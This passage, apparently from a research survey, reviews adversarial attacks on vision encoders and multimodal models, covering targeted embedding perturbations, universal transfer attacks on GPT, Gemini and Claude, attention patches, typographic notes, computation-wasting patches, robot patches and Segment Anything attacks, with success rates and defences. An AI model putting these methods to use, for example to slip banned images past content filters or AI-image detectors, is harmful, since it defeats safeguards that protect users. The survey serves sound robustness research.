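AdvEncoder could cause errors but couldn't choose them. *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack*, from May 2026, adds that control by means of a "threat image", t, which the attacker picks in advance. A generator then learns to make a separate perturbation for each image by minimising

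2‖f(x′) − f(t)‖ + ‖x′ − x‖.

The first term pulls the altered image's embedding towards the threat image's, and the second keeps the alteration small. If the two embeddings become nearly equal, almost any head will produce the same output for both. For example, an attacker who wanted to get a banned picture past a content filter could choose a harmless landscape as the threat image. They wouldn't need to know the filter's categories, only that it would probably accept the landscape.

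On CLIP ViT-B/32, the attack produced the attacker's chosen answer between 68% and 100% of the time, depending on the datasets. Most of the other experiments used ResNet-18 encoders trained on CIFAR10. On those, the attack succeeded 61% of the time on average when the generator had trained on CIFAR10 and the target system classified animal photographs. The average rose to 98% when the generator had trained on animal photographs too, so the attacker benefits from knowing roughly what kind of images the system handles.

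Moving an image's embedding towards a particular target also required a different method from moving it away from its original position. Replacing the generator with one shared perturbation cut the average success rate on animal photographs from nearly 100% to 9%. Cosine similarity, which works well for untargeted attacks, failed completely on some encoders. It compares only the directions of two embeddings, so the altered image's embedding can point in the same direction as the threat image's and still differ in length.

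### Attacking attention

An attacker can also disturb the encoder's internal workings. In *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks*, Silva, Becattini and Seidenari (2025) targeted the attention weights in the last layer. For each patch, their loss multiplies the clean weights by the attacked weights and sums the products. Minimising this sum moves attention away from the patches that originally received most of it. They tested this loss alone, an embedding loss alone, and both together.

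Embedding attacks worked better against classification and retrieval, and attention attacks worked better against tasks that need spatial detail. With DINOv2 ViT-B and a perturbation budget of 8/255, the embedding attack cut the segmentation score from 0.450 to 0.044, and the attention attack cut it to 0.010. In captioning with BLIP-2, a vision-language model, the embedding attack cut the CIDEr score from 1.29 to 0.19, and the attention attack cut it to 0.08.

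Earlier results from Kowalczuk and colleagues make it doubtful that attention is a special weakness. They attacked the patch embeddings of the same DINOv2 models, on the same segmentation and depth datasets and with the same budget. The segmentation score on ViT-B fell to 0.00, and the depth error rose to 1.29, close to the 1.35 that Silva and colleagues got by attacking attention. The advantage of attacking attention may therefore come mostly from disturbing individual patches, which an attacker can do without touching attention.

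### When the head looks for something unusual

An attack can move an image's embedding a long way without causing a wrong answer. For example, many detectors of AI-generated images consist of a frozen encoder and a small head that classifies images as real or synthetic. An attack that makes the embedding of a dog picture resemble that of a cat picture may not change the head's output, because pictures of either animal can be real or synthetic.

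Musso, Battocchio and colleagues (2026), in *Backbone is All You Need*, compared their own method, SIAA, with the backbone attack of Arakelyan and colleagues on three such detectors. SIAA first trains a substitute head on real and synthetic images, then uses it to aim the perturbation. The perturbation budget was 8/255. The success rates below count only images that the detector had classified correctly before the attack.

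| Encoder in the detector | Backbone attack (%) | SIAA (%) | White-box PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| Swin (a vision transformer) | 51 | 99 | 100 |
| DINOv2 | 28 | 56 | 62 |

SIAA did nearly as well as an attack with full access to the detector, although it never used the real head. The paper's title overstates this a little, because the attacker also needs to know the task and have suitable training images. With only 100 real and 100 synthetic images, the success rate against CLIP was still 98.5%. It dropped to 70% when the attacker's images came from a different dataset and the attacker didn't know how the developer had augmented the training data.

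DINOv2 was clearly more resistant to attack than CLIP in this experiment. Attacks made on the other two encoders also transferred to it only 8% to 10% of the time. Musso and colleagues suggest that DINOv2's training produces more stable features, and that its register tokens (extra tokens that reduce extreme values in the attention maps) make useful gradients harder to find.

DINOv2 has not been shown to be a secure encoder. Pulfer and colleagues reduced a DINOv2 classifier to 0.1% accuracy, and Kowalczuk and colleagues reduced others to zero with the same budget that Musso and colleagues used. The resistance could come from the real-or-synthetic task, the register tokens, or the attack. The white-box attack stalled at 62% but ran for only 14 steps, and it may need more steps or a better loss.

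## Can one perturbation fool many images and many models?

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic don't publish the weights of their main commercial models (GPT, Gemini and Claude), so outsiders can't compute gradients on them. An attacker could still send a service thousands of slightly different images and learn from its answers, but this costs money and the provider may notice. The attacker can instead prepare a perturbation on public encoders, without querying the service, and rely on it transferring to the commercial model.

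A universal perturbation has to work on images the attacker has never seen, and a perturbation that transfers to other models doesn't necessarily do that. In *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested FOA-Attack on GPT-4o. FOA-Attack fits its perturbations to particular images. It succeeded 93% of the time on those images, but only 3.3% when they added the same perturbations to new ones.

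### What makes perturbations transfer

The gradient from one surrogate encoder mixes directions that would harm many encoders with directions that harm only the surrogate. *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction* (2026) argues that the surrogate-specific directions make attacks unstable on other models.

Averaging gradients over several surrogates helps because the parts they share add up while the parts specific to each surrogate partly cancel. Suppose the shared part of each gradient has length 1 and the specific part has length 3, pointing in an unrelated direction each time. With one surrogate, the cosine similarity between the gradient and the shared direction is 1/√10, or about 0.32. With nine surrogates, the specific part of the average shrinks to 3/√9 = 1, and the similarity rises to 0.71. With 64, it reaches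 0.94. Real encoders resemble each other, so their specific parts cancel less and extra surrogates help less than in this example.

Fitting a perturbation to more images also helps it work on unseen ones. When Lu and colleagues fitted a universal perturbation to two images, it worked against GPT-4o on 9% of unseen images. With 5, 10 and 20 images, the rate rose to 27%, 42% and 62%.

Two experiments support this explanation. In *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) developed PRAF-Attack, which also matches embeddings in intermediate layers, choosing layers whose gradients agree with the overall gradient of the surrogates. Removing this component lowered average success on five models from 81% to 63%. In *Beyond Random Starts*, Shahgir, Khan and colleagues (2026) trained a generator network to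 produce perturbations directly. A version with four times as many parameters fitted the surrogates better but fooled other models less often (51% instead of 53%).

Encoders trained on similar data for similar tasks should share more of these harmful directions, but there is little direct evidence for this. *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026), which studies attacks on AI agents that must respect price limits, reports attack success rates of 82% on a CLIP encoder, 52% on EVA-CLIP (a CLIP variant), 45% on SigLIP and 39% on InternViT. These are rounded figures from a preliminary test, and the encoders also differ in size and training data.

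Even a shared encoder doesn't guarantee transfer. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) compared the 20% of patches that mattered most to different models. LLaVA uses CLIP's ViT-L/14 encoder, yet the intersection over union between LLaVA's most important patches and those of CLIP ViT-L/14 was only 0.112, compared with about 0.11 for two random selections. A perturbation therefore has to disturb the target's encoder and also affect the parts of the image that the language model uses for its answer.

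### Earlier techniques for vision transformers

Between about 2021 and 2023, researchers tried to make perturbations crafted on a single surrogate vision transformer transfer better to other models. One technique skips the attention gradients by treating the attention weights as constants, which makes the perturbation depend less on the surrogate's attention pattern. Another updates only a random selection of patches at each step, so that the perturbation doesn't depend on one particular combination. Token gradient regularisation reduces extreme gradients on individual tokens, because these are often specific to the surrogate.

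*Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), a review and benchmark, finds that techniques of this kind make gradients more varied and help with vision transformers. It also shows that adding surrogates isn't enough if they are all alike. A basic attack made using four convolutional networks fooled those networks at least 99% of the time, but a vision transformer only 32% of the time.

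### How X-Transfer works

AdvEncoder had already produced one perturbation that worked on many images, but the attacker needed the target's encoder. In *X-Transfer Attacks*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) looked for one perturbation that would work across images, datasets, models and tasks. They call this "super transferability".

The attack looks for a single perturbation δ that solves

minimise E[(1/k) Σᵢ cos(fᵢ(x + δ), fᵢ(x))] over δ, subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 12/255,

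where E is the average over images x, and the sum runs over k surrogate encoders. The loss needs only an image embedding from each encoder, so it can combine encoders with different architectures and embedding lengths.

Huang and colleagues built pools of 16, 32 and 64 CLIP-type encoders. The smallest contains four ResNets, four ConvNeXts (both convolutional), four Base-size vision transformers and four Large ones. Computing gradients on every encoder at every step would be slow, so the attack uses only 4, 8 or 16 of them at a time, depending on the pool. It chooses those with the highest values of

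Rᵢ + √(2 ln n / nᵢ),

where Rᵢ is a running average of encoder i's loss, nᵢ is the number of times the attack has used that encoder, and n is the total for all encoders. A high loss means that the clean and altered embeddings are still similar, so Rᵢ is largest for the encoders that the perturbation has fooled least so far. The square root favours encoders that the attack has seldom tried. This is a standard rule for "multi-armed bandit" problems, in which a gambler has to choose repeatedly between slot machines with unknown payouts.

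For example, suppose the attack has made 100 selections from three encoders. Encoder A has an average loss of 0.8 after 40 selections, B has 0.3 after ten, and C has 0.2 after 50. Their scores are 1.28, 1.26 and 0.63. The attack picks A, which is hardest to fool, but B scores almost as high because ten selections provide little evidence about it.

After each selection, the attack takes a PGD step to lower the average loss and brings δ back within the budget. It makes one pass through ImageNet in batches of 1,024 images. This produces a fixed pattern that anyone can add to a new picture without further computation. Huang and colleagues have published a collection of these patterns.

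### How well X-Transfer works

Huang and colleagues tested the perturbations on nine encoders that were not in the pools: five from OpenAI and one each from the SigLIP, EVA-CLIP, CLIPA and MetaCLIP families. They define the success rate as the share of the clean score that the attack removes, so a fall in accuracy from 80% to 20% counts as a 75% success rate.

| Surrogates | ImageNet (%) | Average of eight classification datasets (%) | Finding the right caption (%) | Finding the right image (%) |
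|---|---|---|---|---|
| One encoder | 31.2 | 48.4 | 42.3 | 34.5 |
| Pool of 16 | 56.0 | 69.2 | 63.7 | 58.8 |
| Pool of 32 | 62.8 | 73.6 | 70.1 | 65.7 |
| Pool of 64 | 63.4 | 75.6 | 71.8 | 65.8 |

The best earlier attack averaged a 51.6% success rate on the classification datasets. Results varied widely between datasets. With the largest pool, the success rate was 97.8% on the tiny images of CIFAR-100 but 57.1% on STL10, which has only ten classes.

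Most of the gain came from moving from one encoder to 16. Doubling the pool to 32 added 4.4 percentage points to the average, and going to 64 added another 2.0. These later gains may not come only from having more encoders, because the bigger pools also contain larger models and encoders trained on other datasets.

The bandit rule contributed little. With the pool of 16, choosing encoders at random averaged 66.9%, compared with 69.2% for the rule. However, using a single encoder per step did about as well as using all 16 and cut computing from 8 GPU-days to 0.3.

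The surrogates' training data seems to shape the perturbation. Many of the patterns look like buildings, but when Huang and colleagues used four encoders trained on satellite and aerial pictures, the patterns looked like aerial views. Changing the images used to fit the perturbation had little effect on success. The surrogate pools also share training data with some of the targets. The largest pool includes encoders trained on the same datasets as four of the nine test encoders, although OpenAI's five were trained on a dataset that none of the surrogates used. The experiments weren't designed to measure how much success depends on this overlap.

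X-Transfer also affected vision-language models, despite never using a language model to make the perturbation. The results for the pool of 64 were:

| Model | Vision encoder | COCO captions (%) | OK-VQA questions (%) | VizWiz questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFlamingo | CLIP ViT-L/14 | 53.3 | 28.3 | 41.7 |
| LLaVA | CLIP ViT-L/14 | 29.6 | 31.5 | 40.3 |
| BLIP-2 | EVA-CLIP ViT-G/14 | 64.1 | 53.7 | 67.3 |
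| MiniGPT-4 | EVA-CLIP ViT-G/14 | 28.6 | 17.6 | 4.0 |

BLIP-2 and MiniGPT-4 use the same kind of encoder, but the attack did more than twice as much damage to BLIP-2's captions as to MiniGPT-4's. The two systems have different language models and connecting parts. They also use different image sizes, so the perturbation had to be rescaled by different amounts. All four models are several years old, so these results are weak evidence about current systems.

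A targeted version pulls the embeddings of all altered images towards a sentence the attacker chooses. Across ten sentences, the largest pool made the test encoders match an image to the chosen sentence 80% of the time on average, and 57% on ImageNet.

### Why other experiments found weak transfer

Pulfer and colleagues found that attacks rarely transferred between individual self-supervised encoders. Their experiments used much smaller perturbations, one surrogate at a time, and encoders from more varied families.

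The budget probably matters most. Their standard perturbation had a root-mean-square size of about 2.5 grey levels, whereas one that uses the full X-Transfer budget at every pixel has a size of 12. Shahgir and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by running PRAF-Attack with the same three surrogates at two budgets. Average success on open vision-language models fell from 61.6% at 16/255 to 22.5% at 8/255.

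The number of surrogates can't explain the whole difference, since X-Transfer already averaged a 48.4% success rate with a single CLIP encoder as its surrogate. A pool of 16 raised this by about 21 points, so using more surrogates clearly helps within the CLIP family.

The effect of family is harder to isolate. CLIP-type encoders are trained on similar tasks, while DINO and MAE are trained on quite different ones. The drop from CLIP to InternViT in *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* suggests that such differences matter. So does the weak transfer from CLIP and Swin to DINOv2 that Musso and colleagues found. Huang and colleagues didn't test X-Transfer on DINOv2 or MAE, so they have shown "super transferability" only for CLIP-type encoders and models built on them.

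An attacker can avoid depending on a single model family by using surrogates from several. PRAF-Attack normally uses three CLIP encoders, DINOv2 and the encoder from InternVL3-1B, a small open vision-language model.

### Transfer to commercial models

Most recent attacks on commercial models are targeted. The attacker picks a target image and alters a source image so that public encoders produce similar embeddings for both. The commercial model then captions both images, and another language model, the judge, scores the similarity of the captions from 0 to 1. All results below use a budget of 16/255, which allows changes twice as large as the common 8/255.

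| Perturbation | Published | Model | Tests per model | Score needed | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal, one per target image | January 2026 | GPT-4o | 100 targets, 30 unseen images each | Above 0.3 | 61.7 |
| | | Gemini 2.0 | | | 56.7 |
| | | Claude 4.5 | | | 15.9 |
| Made for each image | May 2026 | GPT-4o | 1,000 image pairs | 0.5 | 92.5 |
| | | GPT-5.4 | | | 60.8 |
| | | Gemini 2.5 | | | 81.3 |
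| | | Gemini 3.1 | | | 70.2 |
| | | Claude 4.6 | | | 69.2 |
| | | Claude 4.7 | | | 76.5 |
| Made for each image | November 2026 | GPT-6.1 Sol | 3,000 image pairs | 0.5 | 30.6 |
| | | Gemini 4 Argon | | | 44.6 |
| | | Claude Opus 5.5 | | | 63.9 |

The January results come from Lu and colleagues, the May results from Wang and colleagues, and the November results from Shahgir and colleagues. Shahgir and colleagues started PRAF-Attack from their generator's output instead of random noise, which raised success on the three newest models by 4 to 6 points.

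Most of these models now have successors, including all the GPT, Gemini and Claude versions tested in January and May, and GPT-6.1, which OpenAI has replaced with GPT-6.2. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon are still current as of December 2026, and the attack fooled both often enough to be a practical concern.

The lower attack success rates on the newest GPT and Gemini models don't prove that these models are more robust, because the tests used different images and judges. The choice of images matters a lot. GPT-6.1 Sol was fooled on 37% to 38% of the ImageNet pairs but only 17% of pairs from ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects in unusual positions and settings. Newer versions also aren't reliably harder to fool, since attacks in the May tests succeeded more often on Claude 4.7 than on Claude 4.6.

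The criteria for success are also fairly loose. On the scale Wang and colleagues gave their judge, a score between 0.5 and 0.7 means the captions have the same subject but differ in perspective or leave out details. When they required a score of 0.8, the success rate fell from 60.8% to 17.7% on GPT-5.4 and from 76.5% to 30.7% on Claude 4.7. The universal tests use an even looser threshold of 0.3. Lu and colleagues also checked for three keywords describing each target image, and GPT-4o's captions contained at least one in 52% of cases but all three in only 10%.

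The choice of judge can also change the result. Shahgir and colleagues had GPT-6.1 Terra rescore six open models' captions, which Qwen3.8-27B had already judged. Average success for PRAF-Attack on one of the ImageNet test sets rose from 72.6% to 82.4%, although the images and captions were the same.

These tests measure short captions, and Shahgir and colleagues turned off the models' reasoning where they could and otherwise kept it low. A model that examines an image at length might notice that something is wrong, or it might reason from the wrong description.

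## What can an attacker do with a visible patch or written words?

An attacker who can't alter every pixel of an image may still be able to put a sticker or a handwritten note in front of the camera. A patch attack replaces a small area of the image. The attacker can usually choose any pixel values inside that area, so the limit of a few grey levels no longer applies. A patch can also trigger a backdoor, but only if the attacker has already tampered with the model. A typographic attack needs no optimisation, because the attacker only has to write a misleading word.

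### How one patch captures attention

A patch can exploit the way a vision transformer matches queries with keys. Suppose an image has 197 tokens and all the keys score equally against a query, so each token gets 0.5% of the attention. If an attacker raises one key's score by 5, that token's share rises to 43%. Raising the score by 10 instead brings the share to 99%, and the other tokens then get nearly all their new information from the attacker's patch.

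Two white-box attacks from 2022 exploit this, and both compute a new patch for each image. *Patch-Fool* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) altered one of the 196 patches in a 224 × 224 image. It chose the patch that received the most attention in the fifth layer, then took 250 steps to increase both the classification loss and the attention on that patch.

Altering one patch cut the accuracy of DeiT-Small to 6% and that of ResNet-50, a convolutional network, to 24%. Altering two cut it to 0.2% and 7%. Choosing a single patch at random worked almost as well on DeiT-Small, cutting accuracy to 7%. The attention term also added little. On the larger DeiT-Base, accuracy was 22% without it and 19% with it, so most of the damage came from letting the attacker rewrite a whole patch.

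Transformers sometimes withstand patch attacks better than convolutional networks, though. When Fu and colleagues limited the change inside the patch to 8/255, DeiT-Small kept 67% accuracy and ResNet-50 kept 51%.

Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022) explain in *Give Me Your Attention* why ordinary attacks make poor use of attention. Attention weights come from a softmax function, so a weight already near 0 or 1 barely changes when the scores change slightly. In the transformers they examined, the gradient through the attention weights was typically about 20 times smaller than the gradient through the values. PGD therefore does little to change the weights.

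Their attack, Attention-Fool, works on the scores before the softmax. Each layer contains several attention heads, which compute attention in parallel and have nothing to do with the task heads on top of an encoder. For each attention head, Attention-Fool tries to increase

(1/n) Σⱼ (qⱼ · k*) / √d,

where qⱼ is the query of token j, k* is the key of the attacker's patch, n is the number of tokens and d is the length of each query. It combines the attention heads with a smooth maximum, which favours the ones it can fool most, and adds the usual classification loss. A variant uses only the class token's query.

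The results below are for that variant, on 1,000 ImageNet images with a 16 × 16 patch in the top-left corner.

| Model | Patch area (% of image) | Clean accuracy (%) | Ordinary patch attack (%) | Attention-Fool (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, 224 pixels | 0.5 | 85.0 | 3.1 | 0.1 |
| ViT-B, 384 pixels | 0.17 | 86.4 | 13.2 | 1.9 |
| DeiT-B, 224 pixels | 0.5 | 82.0 | 16.8 | 13.1 |
| DeiT-B, 384 pixels | 0.17 | 82.0 | 41.7 | 40.6 |
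| ResNet-50, 224 pixels | 0.5 | 80.6 | 49.0 | – |

The attention loss made a large difference on some models and almost none on others. It worked most clearly against DETR, a transformer-based object detector. With this loss, a corner patch covering less than 0.64% of the image cut one version's mean average precision from 54.4 to 2.1, while an ordinary patch attack cut it only to 31.8. Lovisotto and colleagues ignored detections that mostly overlapped the patch, so the detector was missing objects elsewhere in the image.

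Neither paper tested CLIP, DINOv2 or SigLIP, which also use dot-product attention and may share the weakness. Silva and colleagues disrupted attention in DINOv2, but with faint noise over the whole image. The more recent evidence on patches comes mainly from robot-control models.

### Defences that look at attention

One defence smooths the attention weights so that no token can dominate. In the example above, halving all the scores before the softmax would reduce the patch's share of attention from 99% to 43%. ARMRO masks suspicious patches, and ViTGuard checks the attention maps for signs of an attack.

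*Safety at Scale* lists tests of three defences: smoothed attention on DeiT and ResNet, ARMRO on ViT and DeiT, and ViTGuard on ViT. The list doesn't show whether any of them was tested against an adaptive attack, which is designed with full knowledge of the defence. Without that evidence, none of them should be considered proven.

An adaptive attacker could add a penalty to the loss whenever the patch attracts too much attention. The Patch-Fool results suggest this might work, since a patch optimised without any attention term still reduced DeiT-Base's accuracy to 22%. That patch may have attracted attention anyway, so someone would have to test this attack directly.

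*Towards Robust Semantic Segmentation against Patch-based Attack via Attention Refinement* (2024) comes closer to an adaptive attack by rewriting the Attention-Fool loss for segmentation models, but an adaptive attack would have to be tailored to the defence, not just to the task. Certified defences avoid this problem by proving that no patch up to a stated size can change the model's answer.

### Patches that waste computation

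Some vision transformers reduce computation by dropping tokens that seem unimportant. A-ViT, for example, gives every token a halting score at each layer and drops the token once its total passes a threshold. *SlowFormer* (Navaneet, Koohpayegani and colleagues) optimises a patch that keeps these scores low, so the model continues to process tokens it would normally drop. The same patch works on all images and measures 64 × 64 pixels, or 8% of the picture.

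They define success as the share of the saved computation that the attack restores:

(computation under attack − normal computation) / (computation with no token dropping − normal computation).

Token dropping normally reduces the smallest A-ViT model's computation from 1.26 billion to 0.87 billion operations per image. The patch raised it back to 1.26 billion, a success rate of 100%. On a larger transformer, the success rate was 60% against ATS and 40% against AdaViT, two other token-dropping methods.

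The attack reduces accuracy by default, although *Safety at Scale* describes it as preserving accuracy. Accuracy on the small A-ViT model fell from 71.4% to 4.7%, which an operator would probably notice. When Navaneet and colleagues added the classification loss to the objective, accuracy held at 68.5% and the patch still restored 92% of the saved computation. They reported this stealthier version only for A-ViT.

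Ordinary adversarial patches had the opposite effect. On a small ATS model, a patch designed to cause errors lowered computation from 0.84 to 0.61 billion operations. ATS keeps fewer tokens when attention is concentrated, so a patch that concentrates attention on itself reduces computation.

Navaneet and colleagues counted operations and didn't measure power on real hardware. *DeSparsify* (2024), which alters images instead of adding a patch, reports a 72% increase in energy consumption on ATS while the model keeps its original classification. *A Survey of Adversarial Efficiency Degradation for Vision Transformer* (2026) reports that attacks fitted to each image are often slightly more successful than a universal patch, but an attacker can't put an image-specific attack on a wall and leave it there.

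Adversarial training with a growing set of patches reduced SlowFormer's success on A-ViT from 100% to 34%, and the model's accuracy under attack was 65.8%. The test included no other attacks. A developer could also cap the number of tokens each layer processes. This limits the extra computation whatever the attacker does, although a low cap could hurt accuracy on complicated scenes.

### Words that override objects

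Text in a picture often gives a clue to the caption, so CLIP's image encoder learned to read as well as to recognise objects. In 2021, Goh and colleagues showed that this makes CLIP vulnerable to typographic attacks. A written word moves the image's embedding towards the embedding of that word, so a picture of a cat with "Goose" written over it can end up closer to "a photo of a goose" than to "a photo of a cat".

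The best evidence with real handwriting comes from *SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025). Nine people used nine smartphones to photograph objects next to sticky notes with unrelated words on them. The 1,162 pictures show 660 kinds of object and 206 words. For comparison, the researchers made one copy of each picture with the writing covered and another with the word added digitally. Each model had to choose between the object and the written word.

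| Model | Writing covered (%) | Handwritten word (%) | Digital word (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 at 336 pixels (OpenAI) | 99.2 | 33.9 | 26.4 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 (trained on LAION-2B) | 98.7 | 69.2 | 52.3 |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | 99.2 | 81.4 | 75.5 |
| LLaVA 1.6, 7B | 97.5 | 58.4 | 61.5 |
| LLaVA 1.6, 34B | 99.0 | 84.9 | 85.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3 | 91.1 | 90.3 |
| GPT-4o | 99.5 | 96.8 | 94.6 |

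Across 99 image-text encoders, handwritten words lowered accuracy by 26 percentage points on average. OpenAI's CLIP scored well below the 50% expected from guessing, so it classified images by the written word more often than by the object.

All the LLaVA models in the table use that same CLIP encoder. The 34B version did much better than the 7B version, which suggests that a stronger language model can partly make up for a vulnerable encoder. Size alone doesn't guarantee this, since the 13B version scored only 58.0%. OpenAI and Anthropic have since replaced GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.

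Scores on the handwritten pictures also varied with training data, from 68% to 92% for the same ViT-B/16 architecture. Some of the more robust versions may be more robust because they are worse at reading.

Westerhoff and colleagues conclude that digital text is a reliable substitute for handwriting. That seems about right for the vision-language models, but digital words harmed the encoders in the table more than handwritten ones did, by 6 to 17 points. Tests with pasted text may therefore exaggerate the danger to an encoder. The two-way choice also makes the attack easier, because the written word is always one of the possible answers.

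### Switching off the attention heads that read

Earlier defences didn't explain how CLIP reads words in an image. PAINT fine-tunes CLIP on synthetic attacks and then averages the new weights with the old ones, as *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) describes. Defense-Prefix puts a learned token before each class name and leaves the image encoder unchanged, so it can't help a system that uses only image embeddings.

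*Dyslexify* (Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) trained simple classifiers on CLIP's class token at every layer to find the parts of the model that process written words. Information about the object built up gradually, but information about the written word appeared abruptly in the second half of the network.

Dyslexify then adds text to the bottom of 10,000 photographs and measures how each attention head distributes its attention. A head's score is the text's share of the class token's attention to patches. For example, if the class token gives 60% of its attention to itself, 30% to patches with text and 10% to other patches, the score is 0.3/0.4 = 0.75. Dyslexify goes through the heads from the highest score down and switches off those that help the attack, so that they no longer write to the class token. It ends the search before accuracy on clean images falls by a full percentage point,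 and switches off at most 10.1% of a model's attention heads.

To check that these attention heads cause the problem, Hufe and colleagues varied how strongly the heads attended to the image patches. The more the heads attended to the patches, the stronger the attack became.

Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, found the reading heads without labelled images. They trained a small network to break each attention head's output into separate features, then checked which pictures activated each feature. The pictures that activate a feature for ducks look alike, while those that activate a feature for a word have little in common except the text. The method suppresses the attention heads dominated by word features.

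They compared the methods on five sizes of CLIP model. The figures are average accuracies, and the last three columns are datasets of real typographic attacks.

| Defence | Clean ImageNet-100 (%) | RTA-100 (%) | Disentangling (%) | PAINT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5 | 55.1 | 45.6 | 55.1 |
| Defense-Prefix | 81.4 | 63.6 | 67.8 | 67.8 |
| Dyslexify | 81.3 | 66.1 | 63.7 | 70.9 |
| Label-free method | 80.5 | 69.9 | 82.4 | 70.9 |
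| Label-free method, only when needed | 81.4 | 67.7 | 76.8 | 68.4 |

The last version suppresses an attention head only when its output is stronger than usual for pictures without text. Liu, Ye and colleagues call this defence "adaptive", but they didn't test it against adaptive attacks, meaning images designed to defeat it. An attacker who knew about the threshold could look for writing that keeps the head's output just below it and still changes the model's answer.

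Hufe and colleagues didn't run an adaptive attack either. They argue that one isn't feasible because typographic attacks are non-differentiable, so the attacker has no gradient to follow. This isn't convincing, because an attacker can still try thousands of words, fonts, sizes and positions and keep whatever works.

Dyslexify also protects only the class token. LLaVA and similar models use the patch tokens, which still contain the text. A model that can't read is also a poor choice for documents or road signs. Dyslexify makes more sense for tasks such as skin-lesion diagnosis, where added text lowered a CLIP-based model's accuracy by up to 22% and Dyslexify recovered most of the loss.

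### What has worked in front of a camera

SCAM contains photographs of real handwritten notes, which makes typographic attacks the best-supported physical threat to CLIP-type encoders. The Patch-Fool, Attention-Fool and SlowFormer experiments were all digital, and a printed patch would also have to work despite changes in lighting, distance, angle and colour. Patch-Fool and Attention-Fool would be even harder to use against a moving camera, because they fit each patch to one exact image and the camera's view keeps changing.

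Physical attacks on older, specialised vision systems have a longer record. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists 14 attacks on visual perception as physical, including 2018 attacks on road-sign classifiers. All 14 target classifiers, detectors or trackers built for a particular task. The paper's table lists real-world data for four of them and only a simulator for another four. The table's only attack on CLIP's image encoder is digital.

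There is reasonable evidence that physical objects can fool individual components of driving systems, but little evidence about cars that use a general-purpose encoder. SCAM includes words such as "pedestrian" and "no left turn", but it tests only whether a model names an object correctly, not how a vehicle would act on the answer.

Robotics researchers have begun to attack vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and instructions into movements. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) optimises a single patch to work across viewpoints and scenes, and pastes it into the camera images at random positions. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities* (2026) puts a patterned sphere in the robot's workspace and designs the pattern using only the model's outputs. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) aims for natural-looking patches that make the robot perform an action the attacker chooses. These designs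 suit physical use better than a patch optimised for one image, but a printable design still has to be tested on a real robot.

*Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) describes the attack most directly linked to shared encoders. An attacker can make a patch using a public robot model, then use it against versions that other people have fine-tuned for different tasks. The patch makes the vision encoder produce strong features resembling those of a robot, as if a second arm were in the scene. The proposed defence checks what the camera shows against the robot's measurements of its own position. An attacker who knew about this defence would try to disrupt the robot's movements without producing those robot-like features.

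## How vulnerable are the Segment Anything models?

The Segment Anything models outline objects without naming them, so an attacker has no class label to change. Attackers usually try to make the outline disappear or move it to the wrong place instead. They have managed this on all three generations, mostly by using the weights that Meta publishes. (Backdoors are another route, which Guan, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *BadSAM*, demonstrated on customised versions of SAM.)

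### How the design changed

The original SAM has three parts. An image encoder, a vision transformer, turns the picture into features. A prompt encoder turns the user's point or box into vectors. A small mask decoder combines the two and gives each pixel a number, and pixels above zero form the mask. The image encoder doesn't use the prompt, so an attacker who corrupts its features can ruin the masks for every prompt.

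SAM 2 extends SAM to video. The user prompts only the first frame, and the model stores that prompt along with features from recent frames in a memory bank. For each new frame, attention layers combine the current features with the stored ones before the decoder draws a mask. Memory helps the model handle a bad frame, but an error that enters the memory can persist after the attacker has stopped altering frames.

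SAM 3 finds every object that matches a phrase. Its detector proposes candidate masks, and a tracker with a memory like SAM 2's follows the objects through a video. The detector also estimates how likely the concept is to be in the image. If this estimate is low enough, the model discards every candidate, so an attacker could hide objects by lowering the estimate, without distorting their masks.

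### From one prompt to every prompt

The earliest attack came out in May 2023, a month after SAM. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Attack-SAM*, used PGD to minimise the average over all pixels of

(max(v, −10) + 10)²,

where v is the decoder's number for a pixel. Background pixels typically have values around −10. A pixel at +6 adds 256 to the sum, one at −4 adds 36, and one at −10 or below adds nothing, so the attack concentrates on pixels that are still in the mask. Ten steps at a budget of 8/255 cut the overlap between the attacked and original masks from 1.0 to 0.05.

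The result depended on where the user clicked. When the attack targeted one point and the user clicked another, the overlap was still 0.42. Targeting 100 points at once lowered the overlap to 0.12, and targeting 400 lowered it to 0.10.

Researchers began attacking the image encoder alone to avoid needing to know the prompt, according to *SAM Encoder Breach by Adversarial Simplicial Complex Triggers Downstream Model Failures* (2025). An early example, *Black-box Targeted Adversarial Attack on Segment Anything (SAM)* (2023), presents an attack intended to make SAM produce the mask belonging to a different image.

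In *DarkSAM*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2024) looked for one perturbation that would work on any image with any prompt. For each training image, DarkSAM picks random points or boxes and merges the resulting masks into a single outline of the main objects. It then pushes the decoder's values below zero inside this outline and above zero outside it, so that SAM marks the objects as background and the background as object. Another loss term changes fine texture, as AdvEncoder does, but preserves coarse shapes.

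The attack needed only 100 training images from SA-1B, SAM's own dataset. On 2,000 other SA-1B images, it cut mean intersection over union (mIoU) from 77.2% to 0.1% with point prompts and from 89.4% to 5.2% with box prompts. A perturbation trained on street scenes was less effective but still reduced mIoU to 22.1% with points and 16.1% with boxes.

### Attacking the memory of SAM 2

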